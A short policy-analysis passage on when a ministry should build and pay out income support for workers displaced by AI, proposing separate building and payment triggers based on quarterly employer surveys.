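A trigger also has to leave time to act. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can wait for measurable job losses before activating support for workers, but must build the systems to deliver it years earlier. Suppose the ministry's income-support system takes 18 months to build, and mass dismissals usually begin 12 months after large employers stop checking AI's work. If the ministry starts building only when those employers stop checking, the system will usually be ready six months after the dismissals begin.

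It would need one trigger for building and another for payment. The ministry could survey employers every quarter and reconsider whether to build once a fifth of them expected to remove human checks within the next year. Payments could depend on actual redundancies. If the share of employers reached that threshold and the ministry still decided not to build, it should have to publish its reasons within a month.
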